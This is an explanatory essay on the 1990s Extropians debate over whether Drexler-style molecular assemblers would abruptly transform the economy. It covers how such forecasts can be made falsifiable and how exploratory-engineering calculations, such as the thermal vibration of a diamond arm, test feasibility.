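# Can an Abrupt Technological Discontinuity Be Proven in Advance?

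## What is a universal assembler, and what was the argument about?

A universal assembler is a hypothetical molecular-scale machine that could be programmed to build almost any stable structure, including a copy of itself. The American engineer Eric Drexler described such machines in *Engines of Creation* (1986), the book that made "nanotechnology" a familiar word. In September 1996, futurists on the Extropians mailing list, who expected technology to remove most of the limits on human life, argued about what an assembler would do to the economy. Some thought it would suddenly overturn the economy. Others expected it to create just one more industry, and complained that nobody had demonstrated otherwise.

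### The machine Drexler described

In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, a later edition of the book, Drexler (2023) calls the technology behind everything from flint chips to silicon chips "bulk technology", because it handles atoms in large groups without controlling where each one goes. Molecular technology would handle atoms and molecules individually.

An assembler is a tool that would hold a reactive molecule against a chosen spot on the workpiece and, where necessary, push until a bond forms. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a technical survey, call this mechanosynthesis and contrast it with ordinary synthesis in solution, where molecules have to drift into each other. Molecular manufacturing means making whole products this way. In the 1990s its followers mostly called it "MNT", for molecular nanotechnology. Freitas and Merkle base their account of the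 machine's interior on Drexler's 1986 text, which describes a factory smaller than a living cell, with nanomachines on a molecular framework, conveyor belts between them, and a set of arms on the outside for building replicas. An advanced assembler of a million atoms could have as many as ten thousand moving parts, each averaging about a hundred atoms.

The idea of a machine that builds copies of itself is older. Hall, in *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems*, credits the basics to the mathematician John von Neumann in the 1940s. Von Neumann had to avoid an apparent regress, because if a machine builds a complete copy of itself from a blueprint, the blueprint seems to need to contain a blueprint of itself, and so on. His design has four parts: a constructor that builds whatever machine a blueprint describes, a copier that duplicates blueprints without interpreting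 them, a controller that runs these two in order, and a blueprint of the constructor, copier and controller. The controller first has the constructor build a new constructor, copier and controller. It then has the copier duplicate the blueprint, and gives the duplicate to the new machine. Since the machine uses the blueprint once as instructions and once as text to copy, the blueprint never has to contain itself.

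Von Neumann's constructor was universal within its own artificial world, but a machine does not need to be universal to copy itself. Freitas and Merkle quote a commentator who finds universality "absurdly overkill" if the only goal is self-replication. A machine might copy itself and make only a few dozen other things.

Drexler never claimed that assemblers could make every possible object. The phrase "universal assembler" occurs in *Engines of Creation* (1986) only in a section heading, as Freitas and Merkle point out, and nowhere in *Nanosystems* (1992), his main technical work. *Engines of Creation* also concedes that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist". *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a 2015 review by the American charity evaluator GiveWell, reports him as saying that his proposal does not include a universal assembler of that kind. By then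 he was proposing a factory of desktop size or larger, in which arrays of molecular devices would turn common elements such as carbon and oxygen into a wider range of products than modern industry makes. A first-person article in Times Higher Education, *You have been 'grey gooed'*, adds that studies of molecular manufacturing had been discarding small self-replicating systems for more than a decade. The new design still allowed copying, because Drexler also argued that such factories could quickly make more factories.

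### Why self-copying suggested a sudden break

Most improvements in manufacturing make a product cheaper, but investors, builders and toolmakers still have to expand the factories. If factories could build copies of themselves, their number could double each round, so one factory would become 2ⁿ after *n* rounds. According to GiveWell, the applications Drexler proposed in *Nanosystems* include production systems that could double the capital stock in under 10⁴ seconds (about 2.8 hours). At that rate, one kilogram of equipment would grow to more than a million tonnes after thirty doublings, in about three and a half days.

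Nobody could supply the feedstock and energy for that, or remove the heat, for very long. But the arithmetic makes the first machine seem like the only hard part. On this view, years of laboratory work have almost no effect on the economy until that machine exists, and then the only limits are materials, energy and knowing what to build. Someone who pictures it this way will expect an abrupt change rather than the gradual change that earlier manufacturing technologies brought.

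The weak spot is "knowing what to build", because doubling adds more machines but no new designs. Anders Sandberg, then writing from the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, pointed this out during the 1996 exchange. In *Re: The Singularity and Nanotechnology*, Sandberg (1996) granted that an assembler can build an identical assembler, but said that a better one, or a different one for use in the bloodstream or in space, would take work and expertise. He noted that programmers keep writing new compilers even though the old ones are all essentially equivalent.

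### Artym and Burkhead

The dispute ran through two threads at once, "SCI and ECON Nanotech" and "The Singularity and Nanotechnology". The second was named after the Singularity, a predicted point past which existing ways of understanding human affairs would fail. Rich Artym, a British software engineer from the free-software movement, argued most insistently for a break. His chief opponent, Lyle Burkhead, agreed that something momentous was coming but saw no reason to assume that nobody could understand it.

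Artym (1996) made the fullest case for a break in *Re: SCI and ECON Nanatech*. He argued that nanotechnology would for the first time let people replicate the means of production itself, using elements freely available around them. Production would then depend on feedstock and energy rather than capital or manpower. For example, someone who can program a nanosystem to extend a saltwater pipe a short way into the rock under his own property can, in principle, let it run on to the nearest ocean with no extra capital or labour. The present economy depends on everyone having to buy things, because hardly anybody can do anything large alone. Artym thought that if people no longer had to buy, the trade that keeps the economy going would stop.

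When the economist Robin Hanson objected that firms also pay to retool, to invent and to market, Artym answered on 24 September that retooling vanishes when software configures the tool. He added that the assembler itself would cost nothing, since the "cost of development divided by infinite replication gives zero". This is true only of the development cost per copy, and only if the owners of the design let everyone copy it. Artym expected usable systems to enter the public domain eventually, with a non-commercial movement doing for nanotechnology what free software had done for programs. That is a forecast about property and politics, and it doesn't follow from the physics of assemblers.

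Burkhead's reply, *The Singularity and Nanotechnology* (1996), starts from the premise that everything costs something. He expects molecular manufacturing to emerge inside the existing capitalist economy, where "Factories will still be factories." They will need elaborate buildings, costly equipment and people with rare skills, and their investors will want their money back. He supports this with an argument about complexity. Drexler had used the term "genie machine" for an artificial intelligence with assemblers that would produce whatever one asked for. Burkhead argues that the economy of a large industrial country is already such a machine. He thinks the United States and Japan can make practically anything, but doubts that Norway or Taiwan can. He puts the number of jobs inside a genie machine at a hundred million, and argues that shrinking the workers would not reduce it. Even if all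 of Japan fitted into a beach ball, asking it for a ship would be like asking the real Japan for an object the size of the Earth.

The beach ball comparison leaves out copying. A system that doubles in hours would not stay that size, and Burkhead's Japan cannot double that fast. The count of jobs assumes that making everything from molecules needs as many separate skills as making everything from ore, oil and timber, but the assembler was attractive because a few operations, in different orders, might replace many trades. Billy Brown, another list member, objected in 1999 that the comparison with an industrial nation was too crude to predict anything. In *Geniebusters*, Burkhead (1999) asked in return for a structured argument that the breakthrough could come from something less general than an economy. That demand is fair, because von Neumann's design shows that a modest machine could copy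 itself without showing that it would transform the world.

Burkhead (1996) also argued, in *SCI and ECON Nanotech*, that any system capable of creating a pipeline contains many points at which somebody who understands the purpose of the whole has to decide something. This was his reply to those who pointed to automated chip factories. He later argued that either people have to program the robots, in which case the labour isn't free, or the robots make their own decisions, in which case, he wrote in April 1999, they are agents and will want to be paid. He called this "a logical point, not a technical point", but it also assumes that nothing can exercise human judgment without wanting something for itself. Burkhead supports that premise mainly by likening such robots to a building contractor, which gives a reader who doubts it little reason to accept it.

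Both men had arguments, but neither had anything the other would accept as a demonstration, and most of the ill temper came from that. Hanson (1996), in *The Singularity and Nanotechnology*, thought Burkhead's scenario was the simplest one to expect and put the burden on anyone who expected otherwise. A few days later he called Artym's statements "baldface claims". Artym replied that trade is obviously the lifeblood of the economy and that he didn't need to argue for it. This missed the point, since Hanson doubted that assemblers would end trade. Burkhead's own verdict survives as a quotation in Artym's post of 28 September. Burkhead wrote that Artym kept asserting his thesis in capital letters, and that in any size of type it would still be "just an unsupported assertion". Artym took this as disbelief in nanotechnology and declared the discussion over, saying that as an engineer he would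 rather make it happen.

Burkhead was open to the same charge. On 25 September he had proposed to "calibrate" the assembler by judging an unfamiliar project against a familiar one of equal difficulty. He wrote that a system that builds anything to order is like a termite colony that a biologist could reprogram to put up any building, or a tree that would grow any wood one specified. He argued that the nanotechnologist would need as long as the biologist, plus the time to invent the atomic machinery that biologists find ready-made. He called the two tasks isomorphic, meaning that every step in one has its counterpart in the other. Artym retorted that "demonstrating isomorphism takes more than just saying you see it". He was right, because Burkhead had chosen living things for his comparison and then used their difficulty as his estimate.

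The passage Artym quoted also contains a concession that he passed over. Burkhead wrote that if anyone could show that "Extropian Nanotech" would exist, then it would obviously change the economic system. He meant the full version, in which a household makes everything it needs from matter and energy. A few days earlier, Burkhead had accused Artym of conflating different kinds of change. Honeycombing the Earth's crust with pipelines, he argued, would alter people's economic situation, as the Erie Canal and the railways did, but not the economic system, still less the laws of economics. The two men therefore agreed more about the consequences of a true genie machine than their heated exchange suggests. They disagreed about whether such a machine was coming, and about whether anything less would change the economic system.

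### What "incommensurable" means

The word "incommensurable" comes from Greek geometry, where it describes two lengths, such as the side and diagonal of a square, that have no common unit that fits a whole number of times into both. Thomas Kuhn, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), applied it to rival scientific theories. Physicists before and after Einstein both speak of "mass", but they do not mean quite the same thing by it. People on opposite sides of a scientific revolution may also disagree about which problems a good theory has to solve. They can still argue, but they have no neutral standard for settling the argument. Artym came near this sense when he told Hanson that anyone who accepted nanotechnology but denied its immense consequences would be living in a thought space "disjoint" from his own.

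Applied to a technology, "incommensurable" describes an event rather than a pair of theories. A technology is incommensurable with what came before if the two share no common scale, so that earlier trends supposedly have no bearing on it. Burkhead used the word this way in 1999 to state the view he rejected. He asked, "Is there going to be an event that is incommensurable with everything else?", and his answer was on his website, Geniebusters. The passage he quoted from it that April says that nanotechnology is "commensurable with other technologies" and will emerge gradually, at the pace of technology in general.

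In 1996 the same disagreement continued in different terms. John Clark wrote that in the Singularity people would become their tools, and that nothing else was like it. Burkhead wanted to fit whatever was coming into "the same causal nexus" as everything else. Hanson asked people to stop saying "effectively zero price" and to say which price would be much smaller than which other price, in effect asking for a common scale.

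A discontinuity is a jump in some measure of technology far above what its earlier trend predicted, which is different from incommensurability. If the cost of a kilogram of diamond fell ten-thousandfold in a year, that would be an enormous discontinuity, but the old and new costs would still be commensurable because both are in dollars. Calling an event incommensurable with what came before implies that there is no common scale on which to measure a jump.

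### Four separate claims

"Nanotechnology will change everything" packs together at least four claims, and a person can accept any one of them and reject the next.

1. **The machine is possible.** Physical law permits an assembler of some stated generality to exist and work. GiveWell found no scientific consensus on this even for Drexler's later and more limited design. Burkhead granted control over individual atoms and even nanosystems that build skyscrapers. What he ruled out was an intelligent machine that does it all for nothing.

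2. **Someone will build it.** This takes a route from present tools, money, and people who want the result. A machine can be possible for centuries without anyone making it.

3. **It will arrive suddenly.** The disputants meant different things by this. Burkhead attacked the idea that designers would prepare the whole assembler in advance, so that it came into existence all at once. Artym, on 29 September, spoke of an explosion on an unprepared world, but he had in mind a development of about twenty years, which he thought too short for economic institutions to adapt. He admitted that the estimate rested largely on "feeling". Twenty years from then was 2016, and no assembler had appeared.

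4. **It will transform the world quickly.** An assembler might turn up overnight and then wait years for designs worth building, or for the law to let anyone use it. Hanson and Dan Clemmensen, another list member, argued about speed in this sense.

Artym tended to treat the fourth claim as settled for anyone who accepted the second. If Hanson believed nanotechnology would happen but still doubted its consequences, Artym saw "nothing to discuss at all".

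## Is a future breakthrough a matter of fact or of opinion?

On 22 September 1996, Hanson asked Dan Clemmensen to defend a forecast. Clemmensen replied that he believed molecular manufacturing would make it cheaper to produce almost anything locally than to ship it from a central plant, but admitted that this was a gut feeling and that he had no time to do the research. He wrote that Hanson was free to assume the opposite, but "without a working MNT example, all either of us ...".

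Hanson replied the next day that he didn't want to assume either. He wanted people who speculate about such things to admit their uncertainties at the start, rather than at the end of a long conversation.

"Opinion" covers two different situations here. If someone prefers rubies to diamonds, no measurement could show that they are wrong. If someone guesses that a ruby weighs two grams, they also have only an opinion until somebody fetches a scale, but the guess is right or wrong all the same. Clemmensen had made a guess about quantities. Local production beats central production when

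*c*(local) − *c*(central) < *t*,

where the two *c*'s are the costs of making an item in each place and *t* is the cost of transporting it. Nobody had these figures in 1996, but whether the inequality holds has nothing to do with taste.

As evidence, Hanson recalled that production, including the labour to run it, takes only about 15 percent of American GDP. If so, making production free would directly save at most that 15 percent, unless it also cut the cost of inventing, retooling and marketing. Clemmensen expected those costs to shrink as people swapped designs the way cooks trade recipes. Hanson thought this might happen eventually, but not in the early years they were arguing about. So a statistic about the existing economy had some bearing on a machine nobody had built, and Clemmensen was too quick to say that they had only opinions.

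### Popper's test

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler calls a statement factual if an observation could in principle disprove it, a test he takes from the philosopher Karl Popper. A factual statement can therefore be false, as "lead floats on water" is. Popper designed the test for the slightly different purpose of separating scientific theories from other kinds, but it works well enough on the four claims in "nanotechnology will change everything".

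The claim that the machine is impossible passes the test easily, because one working assembler would disprove it. The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, held this view. *Drexler Smalley Debate* reports that he thought assemblers as Drexler envisioned them were physically impossible, and that he gave scientific reasons, including one he called the "fat fingers problem". The claim that the machine is possible is harder to disprove, because if one design fails, a believer can always propose another. Popper knew that every statement of the form "there is such a thing somewhere" has this difficulty. The remedy is to make a claim that a laboratory could disprove, about a particular design or at least a step that the design depends on, such as "this tool will bond a carbon atom to this spot on a diamond surface 999 times out of 1,000".

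The claim that someone will build an assembler can't be tested in practice unless it has a date. The claim that the assembler will arrive suddenly can't be tested until someone says how short a time counts as sudden, and the claim that assemblers will transform the world can't be tested because "transform" doesn't specify a quantity. Billy Brown wrote in 1999 that he would expect something like the computer revolution if humans did the work, and that a really sudden change required very strong assumptions about the progress of AI. An observation can disprove a conditional forecast like this only if its condition comes true, so the forecast may be factual and still never be tested.

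Burkhead's 1999 claim that robots with human judgment would always want to be paid has a similar problem. One counterexample would disprove it if he had not added "unless you can find some other way to motivate them". If a robot exercised human judgment all day without pay, he could say that it had some other motive, so it is hard to think of a robot that would count against the claim.

### Adding a date, a measure and a threshold

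Someone who predicts an assembler without giving a date can answer every disappointment with "not yet", in 2100 as well as in 2016. An observer would have to watch forever to disprove the prediction. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of how people argue about AI's future, describes an extreme case, in which the forecast gives critics neither a date nor a mechanism to check. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued in 1983 that people could be more certain that the Singularity would happen than of how it would happen. He said that the process could not yet be predicted and was "not important".

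Clemmensen did better by making a prediction definite enough to be proven wrong. In a post that Yudkowsky quoted in October 1997, Clemmensen recalled having predicted in May 1996 that the Singularity would occur within a decade. It had not occurred by May 2006, so the prediction was wrong.

A date is not enough if people can still argue about whether the event took place. Hanson's request to hear which price would be much smaller than which other price supplies part of what is missing, because a price ratio is a measure. The forecast also needs a threshold. A checkable version of "assemblers will transform the world" might read:

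> Before 1 January 2050, a machine weighing at most 10 kg will be on public sale for at most $4,400 in today's money. It will make at least half of the kinds of manufactured household goods in the United States consumer price index, at 1 kg an hour, and it will be able to make a working copy of itself within a year. Five years after the first sale, the average price of those goods, measured in hours of median pay, will be less than a tenth of what it was in the year before the sale.

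The machine's specifications come from people who took the idea seriously. Freitas's *Economic Impact of the Personal Nanofactory* assumes a home machine with this weight, price and speed. If it ran half the time for ten years, it would make about 44,000 kg of goods, so its purchase price would add only ten cents per kilogram. *Social Implications of Nanotech*, a post on the Extropians' later chat list, sets the condition that a plant can copy itself within a year. That is a generous limit, since Freitas's machine would make its own weight in goods in ten hours.

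The condition about "half of the kinds of goods" is there because "general" is relative. *Societal Implications of Nanoscience and Nanotechnology II* applies the word to plants ranging from one that can make most consumer goods to one that makes only mattresses, provided it can make most types of mattresses. Without a stated range, someone who predicted general-purpose manufacturing could claim success even if the only plant built was a mattress factory.

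Once the claims have numbers, each can be judged separately. Suppose the machine goes on sale in 2048 and by 2053 prices have fallen by only a third. Then the people who said someone would build it were right, and the people who said it would quickly transform the economy were wrong. Any single threshold is arbitrary, however. If prices fell to 11 percent of their old level, the forecast would fail, although Artym would have good reason to feel vindicated. A forecaster can reduce this problem by giving several thresholds and a probability for each.

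Measuring a breakthrough in hours of pay puts life before and after it on one scale, so someone who accepts that measure can't also call the breakthrough incommensurable in the strict sense. If they reject every measure, no observation of prices, wages or output can ever count as evidence against the claim, and by Drexler's test it is no longer a factual claim.

### Truth, knowledge and proof

In April 1999, Burkhead asked whether there was a general procedure that would turn such questions into "matters of fact and proof". He ranked this question above whether his own conclusions were true. But a statement can be a matter of fact without anyone being able to prove or even know it.

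Philosophers disagree about whether a statement about the future can already be true, but the assembler dispute doesn't depend on the answer. Aristotle considered the sentence "There will be a sea battle tomorrow." If it is true today, it may seem that nobody can prevent the battle. On the usual reading, he concluded that the battle must either happen or not happen, but that neither alternative is true yet. Many later philosophers have answered that the sentence is true today only because the battle happens tomorrow, so its truth doesn't force anybody to fight. On either view, a forecast about 2050 will be true or false in 2050. The claim that physical law permits an assembler is not about the future, so it is true or false now.

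A question can have a factual answer that nobody can know. The number of ships in the harbour of Athens on the day Aristotle died was either even or odd, but nobody today can find out which. Clemmensen thought the world after a superintelligence was unknowable in a similar way. In July 1998 he wrote that it was impossible to assign a probability to any physically possible action the superintelligence might choose. Hanson replied that, taken literally, this seemed clearly false. He asked whether his forecasts about 2098 would on average be no more accurate than an ancestor's forecasts from 1898. Eugene Leitl, another list member, answered "Essentially, yes", provided that 2098 came after the Singularity. Clemmensen allowed that Hanson's forecasts might be slightly better. Leitl's answer is a factual claim, since somebody in 2098 could score both sets of forecasts.

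Proof is a stricter standard than knowledge. Everybody knows the Sun will rise tomorrow, although logic alone doesn't rule out a catastrophe overnight. A claim about the future can have three kinds of support.

Deduction from accepted physics is the strongest kind of proof available in advance. For example, conservation of mass implies that a factory that doubles its mass every 2.8 hours must take in at least its starting mass of material in that time.

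A well-supported probability is weaker than a proof. An insurer with good records can show that about one house in a thousand will burn this year without knowing which ones. Nobody has comparable records for assemblers, so the probability of a breakthrough has to be estimated from less direct evidence, and informed people can disagree about it.

Observation is the most convincing kind of support. A working assembler would settle whether assemblers are feasible, but it would also make a proof in advance unnecessary.

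A claim can therefore reasonably be called established when an informed opponent, given evidence available to both sides, cannot reject it without giving up something else they accept. A claim can meet this standard before the event, but someone has to state which claim the evidence supports, and whether that claim is that the event will happen or only that it has a certain probability.

Clemmensen made a start on this a week after his remark about opinions. Another poster, who signed as Twirlip of Greymist, had confessed to doubts that useful general assemblers would come soon, but had no strong arguments to offer. On 29 September Clemmensen answered by listing his premises and labelling each one:

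- A factory of molecular machines can build another such factory: "proven in theory".
- Given an assembler, people can build such a factory: also "proven in theory".
- People know how to build the first assembler without already having one: "unproven", though it seemed likely to him.
- People will develop capable design software: "a professional judgement".

This is close to what Hanson had asked for, and it shows where the argument needed more work. Clemmensen took the first two premises from *Nanosystems*, which he found convincing, but he said he lacked the background to evaluate its thermodynamics. Because he could only partly check the result, "proven" is too strong a word for it.

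The labels also let a reader see how doubts add up. Suppose a sympathetic reader gives the first two premises a probability of 0.9 each, the third 0.7 and the fourth 0.6, each assuming the earlier ones hold. The probability that all four hold is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.34. These numbers are only an illustration, but someone who finds every premise likely can still have good reason to doubt the conclusion. Clemmensen put no label on the last step, from the premises to rapid feedback and "economic meltdown", but wrote that he felt it followed.

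### Does a claim need an experiment to be scientific?

Some people call molecular nanotechnology pseudoscience because nobody has seen a nanofactory. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Is Molecular Nanotechnology “Scientific”?*, compares this with doubting the Wright brothers because all earlier flying machines had crashed. "Flying machines crash" was a rough generalisation from a few cases. A quantitative theory of aerodynamics could explain how each earlier machine had crashed and also predict that the Wrights' machine would fly, how high and how fast. When a precise theory conflicts with a rough generalisation, Yudkowsky trusts the theory. So a critic who says that a molecular gear would behave differently from its simulation has to find a flaw in the simulation or propose new physics.

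Yudkowsky calls the belief that nanofactories are feasible a best guess, "merely rational", which will become scientific only when someone builds one. Nobody had calculated the synthesis and behaviour of an entire nanofactory atom by atom, and qualitative arguments sometimes fail even when they start from the best theories. He also thinks it is irrational to declare nanomachines impossible without an argument from physics. In effect, he treats Drexler's claim as probable and well supported but not proven, which is more careful than Clemmensen had been.

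One commenter on the post doubted that anyone held the crude version of the objection, having searched for the phrase "nanotech is pseudoscience" and found nothing. Another offered a better version, contrasting Drexler's work with a paper on LIGO, the gravitational-wave detector. The paper extended curves that experimenters had already measured, and he wanted to see measured curves that reached as far as Drexler's motors. LIGO detected gravitational waves eight years later, in 2015, so a prediction about an instrument can be right before the instrument succeeds. But the commenter was concerned with how far a calculation goes beyond what people have measured, and that distance may be quite different for a single bearing and for a whole factory.

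A lack of refutations is also not a proof. *Nanosantalogical Feasibility* (2007), a critical blog post, discusses a report that Drexler had claimed his ideas were feasible because nobody had disproved them. The report came from another blog and gave no link, and the critic acknowledged that Drexler might never have said it. If he did, the critic is right that the argument is a fallacy. A lack of refutations is stronger evidence for an idea the harder competent people have tried to refute it.

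### Can anyone predict future knowledge?

Popper, who supplied the test for factual claims, also gave an argument that seems to rule out forecasts of this kind. His target in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) was historicism, the belief that history follows laws from which a theorist can predict its next stage. *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out his argument from the preface:

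1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no scientific theory of historical development that would serve for prediction.
5. So historicism is aiming at something impossible, and it collapses.

The argument depends on its second step, which Popper supports by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If someone in 1957 had possessed a complete account of a later discovery, the discovery would have been made in 1957. Popper admitted that this brief reasoning was not a logical proof, but said he had proved elsewhere that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

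This argument weakens Drexler's case less than it might seem to. Popper himself wrote that it rules out predictions only to the extent that new knowledge influences the outcome, and that it still allows predictions of what will happen under stated conditions. The kind of knowledge a forecast requires also matters. *Theoretical Applied Science* defends projecting technology from established science, but treats predicting a new theory as a completely different task. Its example of the second task is predicting a dramatic breakthrough in long-range weather forecasting, because scientists have no demonstrated theory to build on.

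Spaceflight shows how much a person can work out without any new theory. In the early twentieth century, nobody could build an orbital rocket. But engineers understood rocket propulsion and could estimate the strength and weight of large aluminium structures, as Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) explains. Those who studied the matter were confident that multistage chemical rockets could reach orbit.

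The central calculation uses an equation that the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published in 1903, Δ*v* = *v*ₑ ln(*m*₀/*m*₁), where Δ*v* is the speed a rocket gains, *v*ₑ is the speed of its exhaust, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are its masses before and after it burns its fuel. Reaching orbit takes roughly 9.4 km/s, counting losses to gravity and air, and a kerosene engine has an exhaust speed of about 3 km/s. A single-stage rocket would therefore have to weigh about 23 times as much full as empty, which leaves only 4 percent of the starting weight for tanks, engines and cargo. If two stages each provide half the speed, each needs a full-to-empty ratio of only about 4.8, because the rocket drops the empty first stage and no longer has to accelerate it.

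None of this required anyone to foresee a discovery, but it also gave no date. The first satellite flew in 1957, after governments had spent heavily on long-range missiles, and nobody could have predicted that from the equation.

Popper's argument therefore barely affects the claim of possibility, but it weakens the others. Clemmensen's last two premises, about the first assembler and the design software, concern things that people would still have to learn. A forecaster can sometimes predict that people will learn something without predicting what they will learn. In 1996, for example, it was reasonable to expect better design software by 2010. But predicting how fast designers will solve problems that nobody has yet met is much closer to what Popper said was impossible.

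### Do the two sides just differ in temperament?

If these disagreements come from personality, evidence may never end them. Fisher and Severini argue similarly that the prominent debates about AI's future are mostly subjective, philosophical disagreements about technological change rather than about the technology itself. They report that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited AI researchers, attributes the difference between optimists and pessimists to disposition and mood, and says his own concern comes from being "mildly depressed".

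Hinton's remark is about whether advanced AI will turn out well or badly. Fisher and Severini treat that as a later question than whether AI will transform society at all, so his mood explains less here than it first seems to. And even if temperament explains why someone believes a forecast, it doesn't show that the forecast is false. Fisher and Severini also describe the historian Henry Adams, who in the early 1900s extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and predicted that the rate of technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. We can tell that he was wrong without knowing his mood, because 2025 has passed and the rate is still finite.

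Temperament can still affect how likely a person thinks a claim is before the evidence comes in. Bayes' rule multiplies those starting odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose an enthusiast starts at 4 to 1 in favour of a claim and a sceptic at 4 to 1 against. Evidence with a ratio of 10 moves the enthusiast to about 98 percent and the sceptic to about 71 percent. Evidence with a ratio of 100 moves them to more than 99 percent and about 96 percent. Strong evidence nearly erases the difference that temperament makes, but in 1996 the evidence about the economic effects of assemblers was weak and left most of that difference in place.

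The calculation assumes that both people agree on how strongly the evidence counts, but Fisher and Severini give reasons to doubt that they will. The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that each technology grows quickly and then levels off, but he expects a succession of technologies to keep overall progress exponential. Someone who doesn't expect the next technology to arrive on time will give the same chart of past growth a much lower ratio.

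## Can calculation show that a machine is possible before it is built?

Decades before a rocket reached orbit, engineers who understood Tsiolkovsky's equation knew that one could. Drexler wanted to show in the same way that molecular manufacturing was possible. He called his method exploratory engineering, and Robin Hanson's blog post *My Critique Of Drexler* quotes his description of it as the study of "the timeless implications of known physical law". It is meant to show what a machine could do if someone built it. It is not a prediction of whether anyone will try or when the machine will exist.

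Drexler (1991) worked this out at length in his MIT doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation*, which became the textbook *Nanosystems* a year later.

### How exploratory engineering works

Engineers can usually build a prototype, watch it fail and fix it. People who study machines that nobody can build yet can only calculate, which limits what they can study and what they can claim. Their procedure has roughly four steps.

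1. Fix the physics. The engineer uses only theories that experiments have already confirmed. For molecular machines these are quantum mechanics, statistical mechanics and simpler models based on them, such as one that treats a molecule as a set of balls connected by springs.
2. Choose designs that are easy to analyse. Drexler chose stiff parts of diamond-like carbon working in a vacuum. Proteins in water are much easier to make, but in 1992 their folding and bending were very hard to calculate.
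3. Leave wide margins. Where a number is uncertain, the engineer takes a pessimistic value and checks that the design still works.
4. Claim only a lower bound. If one clumsy design would work, the best possible machine is at least as good.

Because of the last step, Drexler doesn't need to know what the best machine looks like. If someone shows that a plain steel beam can span a river, a bridge is possible, whatever kind the town eventually builds.

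With this method, having many possible answers can also be a reason for confidence. For a scientist who wants to know how a particular protein folds, twenty candidates are a sign of ignorance, because the scientist needs the one right answer. An engineer who needs a part that will hold a molecule still is better off with twenty candidates, because only one has to work. An appendix on method in Drexler's *Nanosystems* discusses this under the heading of confidence from "uncertainty".

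Chris Phoenix, a nanotechnology advocate writing for the news site Nanotechnology Now, describes exploratory engineering as a bridge between science, which develops and tests theories, and engineering, which applies the most reliable of them. The method's wide margins protect a design against wrong numbers, but not against an effect the engineer forgot to include. And if a machine depends on a hundred things working, carefully calculating ninety-nine of them doesn't show that the machine is possible.

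### How much would a molecular arm shake?

According to Freitas and Merkle, early critics argued that heat or quantum effects would make all molecular machines impossible. Living cells are full of molecular machines, so this is false. But an assembler's arm would have to be more accurate than most of the machinery in a cell, and calculation can show whether heat would prevent that accuracy.

Atoms at room temperature never stop moving, so the tip of a molecular arm would tremble. If it trembled by as much as the distance between neighbouring atoms, it couldn't pick out one of them. Suppose the arm behaves like a spring with stiffness *K*, which is the force needed to push the tip aside by a given distance. Statistical mechanics gives the spring an average stored energy of ½*kT* in each direction, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature above absolute zero. If σ is the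 typical displacement of the tip, its average stored energy is also ½*K*σ². Setting the two equal gives

σ = √(*kT*/*K*).

At 300 K, about room temperature, *kT* is 4.14 × 10⁻²¹ joules. With a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, σ² is 4.14 × 10⁻²² square metres, so σ is about 0.02 nanometres (nm). A carbon-carbon bond in diamond is 0.154 nm long, between seven and eight times σ.

The unsigned online text *positional assembly of biotechnology as* (2010) points out that scanning probe microscopes, which examine a surface with an extremely sharp tip, already reach a stiffness of about 10 N/m. It adds that an individual error can be several times σ. The bell curve gives the frequency of such errors. If a placement fails whenever the tip strays more than half a bond length (0.077 nm, or 3.8σ) to either side along one line, about one placement in 6,500 will fail. A product that needed a million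 placements would then have about 150 mistakes.

An engineer can fix this by making the arm stiffer. Quadrupling the stiffness to 40 N/m halves σ, so half a bond length becomes 7.6σ and failures fall to fewer than one in twenty trillion. That margin is wide enough to practically eliminate this kind of error.

A simple estimate suggests that such a small arm could be that stiff. Freitas and Merkle describe Drexler's design for an arm 100 nm long and 30 nm thick, with about four million atoms in 49 parts, not counting the base. Drexler intended it to hold a molecular fragment steadily enough to make the fragment react with a chosen end of a carbon-carbon double bond. A solid rod of length *L* and radius *r*, fixed at one end, has a sideways stiffness of 3π*Er*⁴/4*L*³, where *E* measures the stiffness of the material. For diamond, *E* is about 10¹² newtons per square metre, so a rod of this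 size would have a stiffness of about 120 N/m. A real arm would be less stiff because it has joints and hollow parts, but it could lose two thirds of that stiffness and still have 40 N/m.

This answers the objection that thermal motion would stop a stiff arm from reaching one atom rather than its neighbour. Anyone who still holds that objection has to reject either basic statistical mechanics or the measured stiffness of diamond.

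However, the calculation leaves out the chemistry. An arm can hold a molecule over exactly the right atom and still produce the wrong reaction. The calculation also omits other sources of error, such as a tool that has picked up the wrong molecule or a part damaged by radiation. *Nanosystems* treats these separately.

The calculation also doesn't show how to make the first arm. Nobody can carve one from diamond, and the obvious machine for making one is an assembler. *Nanosystems* approaches this problem by backward chaining, which means starting from the finished factory and working out what simpler system could build it, then what could build that. The chain runs back through smaller diamond-like systems to softer machines that work in liquid, and finally to molecular building blocks that chemists could make.

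The formula shows why the early, soft machines in this chain are difficult to build. Protein is a few hundred times less stiff than diamond, so a protein rod with the same dimensions would have a stiffness of about 0.4 N/m, and its tip would tremble by about 0.1 nm, or two thirds of a bond length. Drexler accepted this limit when he described to GiveWell an idea for a molecular 3D printer that would work in liquid and move its head in steps of about a nanometre. He said its parts would not be stiff enough to position small molecules accurately. The early machines would therefore need another way to ensure that the right bonds form, such as letting molecules attach only at sites that the machine has uncovered.

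### Fat fingers, sticky fingers and enzymes

Richard Smalley attacked the chemistry of Drexler's proposal in a *Scientific American* article in September 2001. Drexler answered with an open letter in 2003, and that December an American chemistry magazine printed it with three further letters. Baum (2003), in *Nanotechnology*, introduces the exchange. Drexler compared his theoretical work to studies of spaceflight before Sputnik and of nuclear chain reactions before the Manhattan Project, while Smalley thought the idea was chemically naive.

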